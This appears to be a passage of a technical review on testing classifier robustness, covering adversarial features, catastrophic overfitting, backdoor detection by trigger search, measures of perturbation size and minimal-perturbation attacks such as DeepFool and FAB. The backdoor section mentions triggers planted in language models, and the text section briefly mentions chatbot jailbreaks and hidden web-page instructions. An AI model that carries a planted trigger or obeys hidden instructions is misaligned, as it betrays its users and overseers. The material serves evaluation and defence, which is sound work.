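*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces that meet at bends, and one can count the pieces along a line from an input. An input and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, though they would lie on the same one if the explanation were literally true. The line in the FGSM direction also crossed significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. This rules out a strictly linear response, but the score could still fall overall across many small bends, and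 the success of a one-step attack suggests that it often does.

### Patterns that people do not use

Accumulation explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why training would produce weights that allow it. One possible reason is that such weights can make a classifier very accurate. Suppose each of 3,072 features equals +0.01 for class A and −0.01 for class B, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single feature identifies the class only 54% of the time. The sum of all the features averages +30.7 for A and −30.7 for B, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so a classifier that uses the sum makes fewer than one error in ten million. Training for accuracy should find this rule. Yet lowering every feature by 0.02, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, makes the classifier label nearly every A as B.

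Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real image data contain many patterns of this kind. They call these patterns "features", which are computed from the whole input rather than being single pixel values. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and non-robust if an adversary's small changes can destroy that correlation. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

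Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They chose a new class for each training picture, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with frogs labelled as trucks, for example. They then trained a new network on this set and tested that network on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

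With new classes chosen at random, the network got 63.3% of the test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible patterns from this version would do worse than guessing on the test pictures, but the actual network scored 43.7%. On a restricted set of larger photographs, networks trained on the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%.

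The lower of the two CIFAR-10 figures is the stronger evidence. In the version with random labels, some of the visible patterns may have leaked into the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who obtained a small amount of test accuracy from such leakage. In the second version, the visible patterns point to the wrong class, so leakage cannot easily explain the result.

They also built a training set that kept only the patterns used by a network already trained to resist attacks. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures, so the weakness to attacks comes at least partly from the training data.

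Later work disputes how much this explanation covers. Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no non-robust features, and that training on them does not produce a useful classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a harder test. If these features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

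For a tester, the practical difference is whether retraining helps. Independently trained networks tend to learn the same useful patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made for another network. But Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks. So a minimal perturbation that still works after retraining probably exploits something in the data, while one that stops working more likely exploited a quirk of the old weights.

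### Right at the trained size, wrong below it

The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds perturbed inputs with their correct labels to the training data. FGSM makes these inputs with little computation. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, makes stronger ones by taking several small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within ε. The extra gradients make training slow. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020) reports that training with seven steps took 11.1 hours, compared with 3.2 hours for one step.

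One-step training can fail abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Kim and colleagues credit Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020) with first describing it. Partway through training, accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply. A network tested only with FGSM can therefore look safest when it has lost its protection against PGD.

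Kim and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with ε = 8/255, using three random seeds. At the end they measured accuracy on test pictures:

| Training method | Unaltered (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 50 steps (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| One step, with Kim and colleagues' remedy | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
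| PGD, two steps | 86.6 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 4.5 |
| PGD, seven steps | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 11.1 |

The network in the first row did better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, which should make any tester suspicious.

This happened because the network had learned to resist changes of one particular size. With a linear classifier, moving further in a harmful direction always lowers the margin, so an input that is still classified correctly after a step of size ε is also classified correctly after every smaller step in that direction. This need not hold when the boundary is curved. Suppose the margin is 2 for the original picture, −1 after a change of 2/255 in the FGSM direction, −0.5 after 4/255 and 3 after 8/255. The network passes a test at 8/255, but the minimal perturbation is below 2/255. One-step training uses only the full-size step, so it doesn't penalise wrong answers at smaller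 steps.

Kim and colleagues call this decision boundary distortion. For each picture that the network classified correctly both unaltered and after the full FGSM step, they tested 100 points along the line between the two versions. They measured distortion as the share of these pictures that the network got wrong at one or more of those points. In one long training run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy against PGD collapsed. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and accuracy recovered. Then it came back, and the network never regained its resistance to PGD.

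The two rise and fall together, which does not prove that one causes the other, but the proposed remedy is a more direct test. It checks a few points along the FGSM line and trains on the nearest one that the network gets wrong, or on the full step if the network gets them all right. With this training, the collapse did not occur. In a control, ordinary one-step training used the remedy's average perturbation size at each epoch, but the same size for every picture. That network still collapsed, so the benefit came from finding the right size for each picture separately.

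The remedy looks less impressive in a later comparison. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty fast methods with the same network and training schedule, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues' method classified 38.3% of pictures correctly under attack, against 37.3% for plain one-step training and 44.3% for multi-step training. But Pan and Yao kept the best version of each network from any point in training, as judged by PGD on held-out pictures, so most collapses would not show up in their figures. Kim and colleagues had compared networks at the end of training, where preventing a collapse matters most.

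In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) describes a run of plain one-step training in which accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the network every 25 batches (small groups of training pictures), and found that the fall took only about 75 batches. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose during the collapse, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown an improvement.

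Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which had stayed robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy against PGD. Training therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back. The pictures with the smallest margins failed first, and a second, independently trained network failed on the pictures in a broadly similar order.

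A slightly stronger attack may miss the problem. After the collapse, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86%, although ten steps defeated the network. This is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads the attack to the nearby errors. *Fast is better than free* recommends running five-step PGD on one batch at the end of each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. This check takes little compute, but Pan's result is a reason to use more steps. Pan also reports one run that kept high accuracy against PGD on held-out pictures even though its robustness on the test pictures had vanished.

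Researchers have found some earlier signs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, reports that before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training pictures instead of raising it as intended. Pan found that the FGSM and PGD directions drift apart over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy falls. Neither sign appears in the usual training figures. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse when training with a single step of a different attack, DeepFool, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

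Researchers agree less on why training takes this path. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that collapsed networks had lost almost all the features that several classes share. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues made controlled changes to ordinary image data and could cause the collapse by adding non-robust features that distinguish the classes, the kind of pattern Ilyas and colleagues studied.

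Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that when the perturbations for one class have something in common, the network can learn to identify the class from the perturbation and ignore the picture. They tested this by adding a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the running average for its class. Without the term, the final network got 76.6% of pictures right under FGSM and none under ten-step PGD. With it, the figures were 44.2% and 34.0%, and no collapse occurred. This supports their account, though the term could also have helped by making the perturbations more varied.

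### A short path from a whole class to one target

Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests miss both problems. A search for small changes can find a backdoor's planted pattern, or trigger, but only if the tester looks for a single change that works on many inputs.

A small change suggests a backdoor if it sends every picture of a class to the same wrong class. In a normal network, a change that does this is usually large, because it has to overcome the evidence in all those different pictures at once. In a network with a backdoor, a trigger of a few pixels is enough, because the network learned to respond to it in training. A small change that flips only one picture isn't a sign of a backdoor, because tiny effects across many pixels can add up to flip a picture in almost any network.

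Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, searches for this shortcut with a small set of clean pictures and access to the network. For each possible target class, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

The search looks for a mask with a small ℓ1 size that makes the network assign the altered pictures to the target class. After searching every class, the tester checks whether any mask's ℓ1 size is abnormally small.

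Suppose a network has ten classes and the search returns sizes of 22, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 104, 107, 110 and 115. Their median is 98.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives about 11.1. The class with size 22 lies 76.5 below the median, or 6.9 of these units. Neural Cleanse flags anything above 2, so it flags this class. The class with size 115 scores only 1.5, and a large size would not suggest a backdoor anyway. Medians work better than averages here because one extreme value hardly affects them.

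This search can miss a backdoor that works on only one source class. If the trigger turns only stop signs into speed limit signs, the smallest change that turns every sign into a speed limit sign may be no smaller than usual. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis instead search each ordered pair of source and target classes for the smallest shared change that moves most of the source class into the target class. They then test whether the smallest of these changes is too small to fit a distribution estimated from the others.

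The finer search takes more computation, since ten classes make 90 ordered pairs and a thousand make 999,000. It also needs a stricter test, because small changes are more likely to turn up by chance when more pairs are searched. If 1% of pairs would have a change below a certain size by chance, then at least one of 90 independent pairs will have one about 60% of the time. The tester therefore has to compare the smallest size found with the smallest size normally expected among 90 pairs.

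Both methods can work without the poisoned training data, which helps when somebody else trained the network. But they assume that the trigger is small compared with ordinary shared changes and that few classes or pairs have one. An adversary can break the first assumption by using a large trigger that looks innocent. Miller and colleagues give the example of a pair of glasses on a face. If most classes have backdoors, small sizes become normal and the outlier test can't single them out. With only two classes, there are too few sizes to identify an outlier.

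Networks trained on clean data can also raise false alarms. Two classes may be naturally close, as with speed limit signs that differ in one digit, and the same small change could then move images from one class to the other without any planted pattern. The tester should inspect the recovered pattern before concluding that the data was poisoned. A collapsed network may pose a similar problem, since Zhao and colleagues argue that its perturbations contain patterns typical of each class even without poisoned data. They did not run a backdoor search on such networks.

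By 2026, searching for one small patch covered only some of the triggers adversaries could use. Zhao and colleagues list triggers that warp the whole image, alter its frequencies, blend in a second picture or differ from input to input. A warp may change most pixels, and a trigger that varies with the input may leave no single Δ to recover. Testers can search for other kinds of change, but they have to guess the kind first.

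The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in language models in 2025 are even harder to find this way. A language model that writes free text has no short list of target classes to search. Its trigger is also a phrase, and because words can't be changed gradually, a gradient search can't move directly from a harmless input to a triggered one.

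## Choosing what counts as a small change

If an adversary only needs a person to overlook a slight warp of an image, the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of the warp's size. Before testing small changes, a tester has to choose how to measure size and which sizes on that measure count as small. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, treat these as separate choices. They knew of no stated reasons for the sizes that researchers usually try.

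The measure of a change should depend on who or what the change must get past. If people look at the input, the measure should track what they see. If a program checks the input against fixed rules, size hardly matters, because the program rejects only changes that break a rule. A statistical detector reacts to how unusual the altered input is, which can have little to do with how far it is from the original.

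Suppose a detector looks at two features, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. One adversary takes an average input and raises both features by 1. Another raises one feature by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The two changes have the same size under all four norms. A detector that knows the correlation ρ can use the Mahalanobis distance, which for changes a and b is

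√((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)).

The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the adversary who raised both features and 4.47 for the one who moved them apart. An adversary facing this detector should measure changes by Mahalanobis distance, and so should a tester who plays that adversary.

Distance measures don't help when the defender never sees the original. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone wears a disguise to impersonate another person, and the only thing the defender can notice is that the disguise looks fake.

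### Images and the people who look at them

Most image tests assume a human viewer and measure the size of a change with a norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm matches what viewers notice. They showed people a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and let them strengthen a change one step at a time until they could just see it. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

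Two of the changes to the cat each altered 288 of the picture's red values, moving every one by the same amount a on the scale from 0 to 255. The median viewer noticed the change at a = 62 when the 288 values were scattered at random and at a = 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. No ℓp norm can explain this gap, because both changes have size a · 288^(1/p) under any such norm, so viewers who judged by one would notice both changes at the same a.

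The ℓ3 norm, which almost nobody uses, came closest to the viewers' judgements, though it still varied a good deal from one kind of change to another. The viewers could look back at the original picture whenever they liked, but a real inspector often has no original to compare and would presumably miss more changes.

People can also notice a change and still see the same object, so Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to name what was in a picture for *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Some saw unaltered pictures, some saw pictures altered to fool a network, and others saw pictures altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. The ℓ0 test used handwritten digits, which a member of the team edited by hand to fool people. The other two tests used CIFAR-10 photographs.

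| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, between 4% and 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the average share of correct answers. So of two changes of equal size, one can leave a picture readable while the other makes it look like something else. These changes are fairly large (0.1 is about 25/255, three times the 8/255 that researchers often use on CIFAR-10), and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller ones might not fool people.

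*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared the visibility of four attacks under the same ℓ∞ limit, 16 brightness steps out of 255. Ten viewers each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that half of the pictures were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Viewers picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because viewers had to pick 20 pictures, the results show only how visible the attacks were relative to each other, but the differences were large even at the same ε.

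Norms can also be large when a change looks small, as with the cropped boxing stream. Sharif and colleagues give two CIFAR-10 examples, pictures of a dog and a horse that were shifted and rotated slightly. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the ℓ∞ size of the change is at least 0.87 out of 1.

Perceptual measures are meant to do better. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of the two pictures, and gives identical pictures a score of 1. It has the same trouble with shifts, and the rotated horse scores only 0.36. Sharif and colleagues also pasted one actor's face into a photograph of another. The result scored 0.95 against the original photograph, higher than the 0.87 for the original with some random noise added.

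LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures by the activity they produce inside a neural network, with weights fitted to people's judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposed limiting changes by LPIPS instead of by a norm. It reported a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and viewers' judgements on several kinds of attack, including warps and recolourings, when the network was AlexNet, an early image classifier. Sen and colleagues had poor results with a distance taken from the last hidden layer of another network, so the choice of network and layer seems to matter a lot.

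A measure built on a neural network also has the weaknesses of neural networks. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes people do not notice can overturn such a measure's judgment of how alike two pictures are. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), both LPIPS and the newer DreamSim have this weakness, and several groups have trained more robust versions. If a tester lets an attack search freely within an LPIPS limit, the attack may exploit the measure and return a picture that LPIPS rates as close but a person sees as altered.

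*RAID* (2025), a set of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, has average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for ε of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Its creators decline to call any of the changes imperceptible, because a low LPIPS distance does not show that people cannot see the change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) gives the same warning. It compares attacks of about equal ℓ1 size with and without a cap on concentrated changes, and finds that the capped pictures are closer to the originals on learned perceptual measures.

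A norm is still the easiest way to limit a search, because it can be computed quickly and exactly. The tester can report a perceptual measure alongside it, and should show a sample of the altered pictures to people. The tester should ask them "has someone altered this?" if the adversary needs the change to go unnoticed, or "what is this?" if the adversary only needs people to still recognize what the picture shows.

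### The smallest and largest sizes worth trying on images

An ℓ∞ sweep starts at 1/255 because 8-bit image files cannot store a smaller change. A search over continuous pixel values may return a change of 0.4/255, which disappears in rounding when the image is saved. The tester should round the altered image to multiples of 1/255 and classify it again.

Under ℓ2, changing one value by one step of 1/255 has size 0.004, and changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by one step has size 0.22. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.1 can therefore change at most 650 of the values. Risse and colleagues trace the usual CIFAR-10 sizes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to the same file format, which explains the units but not why testers stop at 8/255.

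A better limit is the size at which people no longer see the original class, because beyond it the classifier may be right to change its answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that 8/255 is already too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained a network that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, leaving 2,629 attacked pictures that it got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those pictures and reported their confidence.

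Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer fitted their label. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong label, so the attack had more or less turned the picture into one of a different object. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%.

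An exact count based on three raters from the research team is not very reliable. The raters also judged only pictures that had fooled one network, and an attack on another network would probably spoil different pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on hardened networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A tester with a hardened classifier should therefore expect labels to start changing at smaller sizes, and has to repeat the check instead of reusing the list.

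In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the reverse fault, where a classifier is too stable and keeps its answer when the true class has changed. They built an image editor that limits the size of the change, and one of them used it to turn handwritten digits into other digits. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label for 88% of the 50 edited digits. At 0.3 the figure was 26%.

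Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its original answer. On the hand-edited digits, this network agreed with the human judges 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was sound, but the network reached 87% partly by ignoring changes that turn one digit into another. Networks they had trained to resist larger changes also agreed with people less often, and every network hardened against small changes did worse on the hand-edited digits than an ordinary one.

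So too large an ε distorts robust accuracy in both directions. Some answers counted as errors are correct for the changed picture, as with the 727 pictures, and some counted as correct are wrong for it. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a better measure of distance can remove the problem entirely. They prove that building a measure that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could then label any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

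A tester can copy their method on a small scale by giving a colleague a few dozen inputs and an editor that enforces ε, then asking the colleague to change each input's true class. If the colleague often succeeds, ε is too large. An automatic attack is a poor substitute, since theirs changed the true class of only 37% of digits at ε = 0.4.

### Records

A loan application or a card payment is a row of named quantities. Some are fixed, some depend on others, and the rest differ in how hard they are to change, but a norm treats them all alike.

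Take an invented lender whose classifier uses monthly income I in thousands of dollars, the share r of income that goes on debt payments, and the number N of past defaults. It approves an application when

I − 20·r − 2·N + 5

is zero or more. An applicant earns 4, pays 2 towards debts and has defaulted once. The share r is 0.5, the score is 4 − 10 − 2 + 5 = −3, and the lender refuses.

The minimal ℓ2 perturbation lowers r from 0.5 to about 0.35, raises income by about $7 and removes 0.015 of a default. That record cannot exist, because defaults come in whole numbers and because payments of $2,000 on an income of $4,007 give r = 0.499, not 0.35. The applicant also could not change the number of defaults, which comes from a credit bureau.

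A search that follows these rules can change only the income and the payments, and must recompute r after each change. Two simple ways to reach the boundary are to claim payments of $1,400, which lowers r to 0.35, or to claim an income of $5,000, which lowers r to 0.4 and adds a point for the income itself. The change to the payments is smaller, at $600 compared with $1,000.

Suppose that hiding $100 of payments takes the applicant 3 units of effort and risk, because the credit bureau reports most debts, while inflating income by $100 takes 1 unit, because it requires only a better forged payslip. Claiming the higher income then takes 10 units and hiding the payments takes 18, so a sensible fraudster inflates the income, even though that is the larger change. The spammer in *Adversarial Classification* makes the same calculation, but here the figures must also agree. An applicant who really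 does pay off the debts isn't deceiving the lender, because the application has improved.

The size of a change depends on its units. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes the same change 1,000 times larger. Testers often divide each feature by its standard deviation, which removes the units and suits a detector of unusual values. But a feature that varies widely between applicants may still be hard for any one of them to fake, and this scaling doesn't account for that.

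### Programs and network traffic

Altered malware must still do its damage. Malware classifiers typically use a list of features, such as which system functions a program calls, and a norm can count how many of these changed. But that count doesn't determine whether the program still works, since adding 50 calls that never run leaves it working, while deleting one call may break it.

In their 2020 paper *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi and colleagues start from the working program. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as programs, rather than the lists of features that a classifier computes from them. An attack there must use changes that the adversary can actually make, preserve the program's behaviour, look plausible on inspection, and survive any clean-up the defender applies first. Changing one feature can also change others.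 If an adversary copies code from a harmless app to gain one innocent-looking feature, the program also gains all the code's other features, some of which may count against it.

Changing network traffic has similar side effects. Suppose a connection sends 20 packets totaling 10,000 bytes, an average of 500. To raise the average to 600, the sender has to add 2,000 bytes of padding, which also raises the total to 12,000 and probably makes the connection last longer. A tester who changes only the average describes a connection that nobody could make. The sender can pad, delay and split packets, but the receiving computer must still be able to process them.

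For these data, bytes added and time lost are more sensible measures of a change's size than any norm on the features, because they reflect the burden on the adversary. The validity check is to run the altered program in an isolated machine, or replay the altered traffic, and see whether it still does what the original did.

### Text

Testers usually measure a change to a text by counting the characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced. Both counts are easy to compute, but they can differ greatly from a reader's sense of how much the text changed.

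Deleting "not" from "The payment is not overdue" is a one-word edit that reverses the meaning. Rewriting the sentence as "The payment isn't late" takes three word edits and hardly changes the meaning. Spelling "free" as "fr3e" changes one character, and any reader still understands it, but a filter that looks up whole words no longer finds "free". Replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter also changes one character. No reader can see the difference, but a program that checks the alphabet of each letter will catch it. The number of characters changed is therefore a reasonable measure when the edit has to get past a spelling checker, but a poor one when it has to get past a reader.

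A small change to a text usually has to preserve its meaning, which no simple formula can measure. Some testers compare sentences with a network that turns each one into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences get similar lists. Like LPIPS, this network stands in for human judgment and can be wrong. For example, it may give similar lists to sentences that differ only by a "not". It is safer to have people label the altered texts without seeing the originals. Tramèr and colleagues mention a project in which Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible, much like editing a 3 into a 5. A tester can use a few such pairs to judge how many edits are too many. The limit should also grow with the length of the text, since five changed words are half of a ten-word message but a tiny fraction of a long report.

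For language models that answer in free text, testers have no agreed measure. Rando and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that attacks on these models are less clearly defined than attacks that make small changes to images. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot can write the request from scratch, so there is no original to measure from. Often no person reads the request, so the user has at most an automatic filter to deceive. Free text also has no decision boundary, so somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count.

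A limit on size makes sense again when other people also see what the model reads, such as a web page in which someone has hidden an instruction. It also makes sense for pictures. The attacks that the ten viewers compared in 2026 target models that answer questions about images. The limit of 16 steps applies to the picture as it would for any classifier, but the tester still needs a judge for the answers.

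| Type of data | Measure of size | Validity check | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | A norm to limit the search, with a perceptual measure beside it | Round to whole steps; have people name the class | Treating a small ε as proof that nobody can see the change |
| Records | Cost of changing each feature that the adversary controls | Recompute dependent features; leave fixed ones alone | Adding up features in different units |
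| Programs | Code added, or number of permitted edits | Run the program and compare its behaviour | Changing features that no working program could have |
| Network traffic | Padding and delay added | Replay the traffic | Changing an average without the packets behind it |
| Text with a fixed set of classes | Share of characters or words edited | Have people label the altered text | Assuming that few edits preserve the meaning |
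| Prompts to open-ended language models | None agreed | Judge each answer against a written standard | Carrying over an edit limit when there is no original text |

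## Finding the smallest change that flips a decision

Once a tester has chosen a measure of size, the next job is to find the minimal perturbation of each input. Write L(x) for the margin, which is negative when the decision is wrong. The search has to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to L(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ being a valid input.

The condition L < 0 makes this problem hard to solve. A neural network's decision boundary is curved and may have several separate pieces, so a search can stop at the nearest point on one piece when another piece is closer to the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that the problem is NP-hard and that exact methods do not scale to large networks.

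Testers therefore rely on searches that can miss the smallest change. The size of any change they find is an upper bound on the true minimum, so a poor search can only make a classifier look more robust than it is.

### Treating the boundary as flat

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the formula for linear classifiers over and over. With two classes and a score f that is zero on the boundary, each step is

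x ← x − f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

Take an invented classifier whose boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with the score f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The input is (2, 0), so the true distance is 1. The gradient there points straight away from the centre, and only x₁ changes:

| Step | x₁ before | Score | Length of gradient | Length of step | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
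| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 | 0.9997 |

The estimates approach 1 from below, so none of these points is inside the circle yet. DeepFool finishes by multiplying the last change by 1.02, which moves the point into the circle, and returns a change of size 1.02.

This example makes DeepFool look more accurate than it is. Suppose the score were instead the natural logarithm of the distance from the centre, which gives the same boundary. At (2, 0) the score is 0.69 and the gradient has length 0.5, so the first step has length 1.39 and lands well inside the circle. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it returns a change about 40% larger than necessary.

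DeepFool can also go in the wrong direction. For example, if the score is x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, the boundary is the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4. Starting from the input (3, 2), DeepFool reaches the boundary after four steps near (1.96, 0.20), which is 2.08 from the input. The nearest boundary point is (1.73, 0.51), at a distance of 1.96. Each step follows the gradient at the current point, and the formula has no term that pulls the search back towards the original input.

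*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) exposes these errors by checking two properties of a true ℓ2 minimum. Such a change ends on the boundary, so shrinking it even slightly should restore the correct label, and it meets the boundary at a right angle. On a CIFAR-10 network, many of DeepFool's changes still flipped the label after shrinking by up to about 10%, and many met the boundary at a slant. *SuperDeepFool* runs DeepFool until the label flips, turns the change towards the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and repeats. This reduced the median change from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations per image from 14 to 32.

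### Putting a price on size

Carlini and Wagner's search combines the two aims, a wrong decision and a small change, into one quantity. In the notation of Pintor and colleagues, it looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖ₚ + c · max(L(x + δ), −κ).

The weight c sets how heavily the objective penalizes a correct decision relative to the size of the change. The parameter κ sets how confident the classifier should be in its mistake, and a tester who wants the smallest change sets it to 0. The second term is then zero once the classifier is wrong, and only the size is left to reduce.

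For the circle with the first score, let t be the distance moved towards the centre. Up to the boundary, the quantity to minimise is t + c·((2 − t)² − 1). With c = 0.3 it is smallest at t = 0.33, so the search stops a third of the way to the boundary. With c = 0.4 the search stops at t = 0.75, and with c = 0.5 or more it reaches the boundary at t = 1. The weight needed to reach the boundary differs from input to input, so the search has to run again for each candidate weight, with the next one usually chosen by repeated halving.

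Searching for the penalty weight takes many queries, meaning passes through the network. Pintor and colleagues gave the method nine weights, with up to 250 steps for each, and tuned its other settings for every image. On a handwritten-digit network hardened against ℓ∞ attacks, the median ℓ2 change it found was 4.22, while their own method found 1.23. The penalty search alone would have made this network look more than three times as robust as it was. On a hardened CIFAR-10 network, the two figures were close, at 0.67 and 0.61. Newer methods of this type, such as ALMA and PDGD, adjust the weight during a single run.

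### Following the boundary

Croce and Hein's method, the fast adaptive boundary attack or FAB, keeps DeepFool's flat approximation but remembers where it started. Each round has four parts:

1. Approximate the boundary with each rival class by a flat surface at the current point, and pick the nearest one. The formula from the first section gives the distances, with gradients in place of weights.
2. Find the nearest valid point on that surface to the current point, and the nearest valid point on it to the original input.
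3. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly past the surface to make a wrong decision more likely.
4. If the new point is misclassified, record it if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original input.

The weight on the original input's projection is

α = min( d / (d + d₀), α_max ),

where d and d₀ are the distances from the current point and from the original input to the flat surface. When the current point is almost on the boundary, d is small and the search stays close to it, because the flat approximation is only good nearby. The cap α_max was 0.1 for small images. After the last round, three extra evaluations on the line between the best point and the original input trim off any excess. The whole search can also restart from random points at half the best distance so far.

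Croce and Hein compared FAB with other attacks on six networks for digits and CIFAR-10, at five values of ε each. Under ℓ2, robust accuracy averaged 35.6% against FAB with 100 restarts, 45.1% against Carlini and Wagner's search and 56.1% against DeepFool. At worst, FAB left robust accuracy 1.6 points higher than the best attack did, while Carlini and Wagner's search left it 65 points higher and DeepFool left it 91 points higher. The ranking was different on larger photographs, where PGD was the best attack in 14 of 15 cases under ℓ2 and 13 of 15 under ℓ∞, and FAB led only under ℓ1.

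FAB also gives the same result when all of a network's scores are multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't change any decision. PGD on the usual training loss can fail completely on such a network, because the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. On one published defence, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB.

### Letting the size limit adapt

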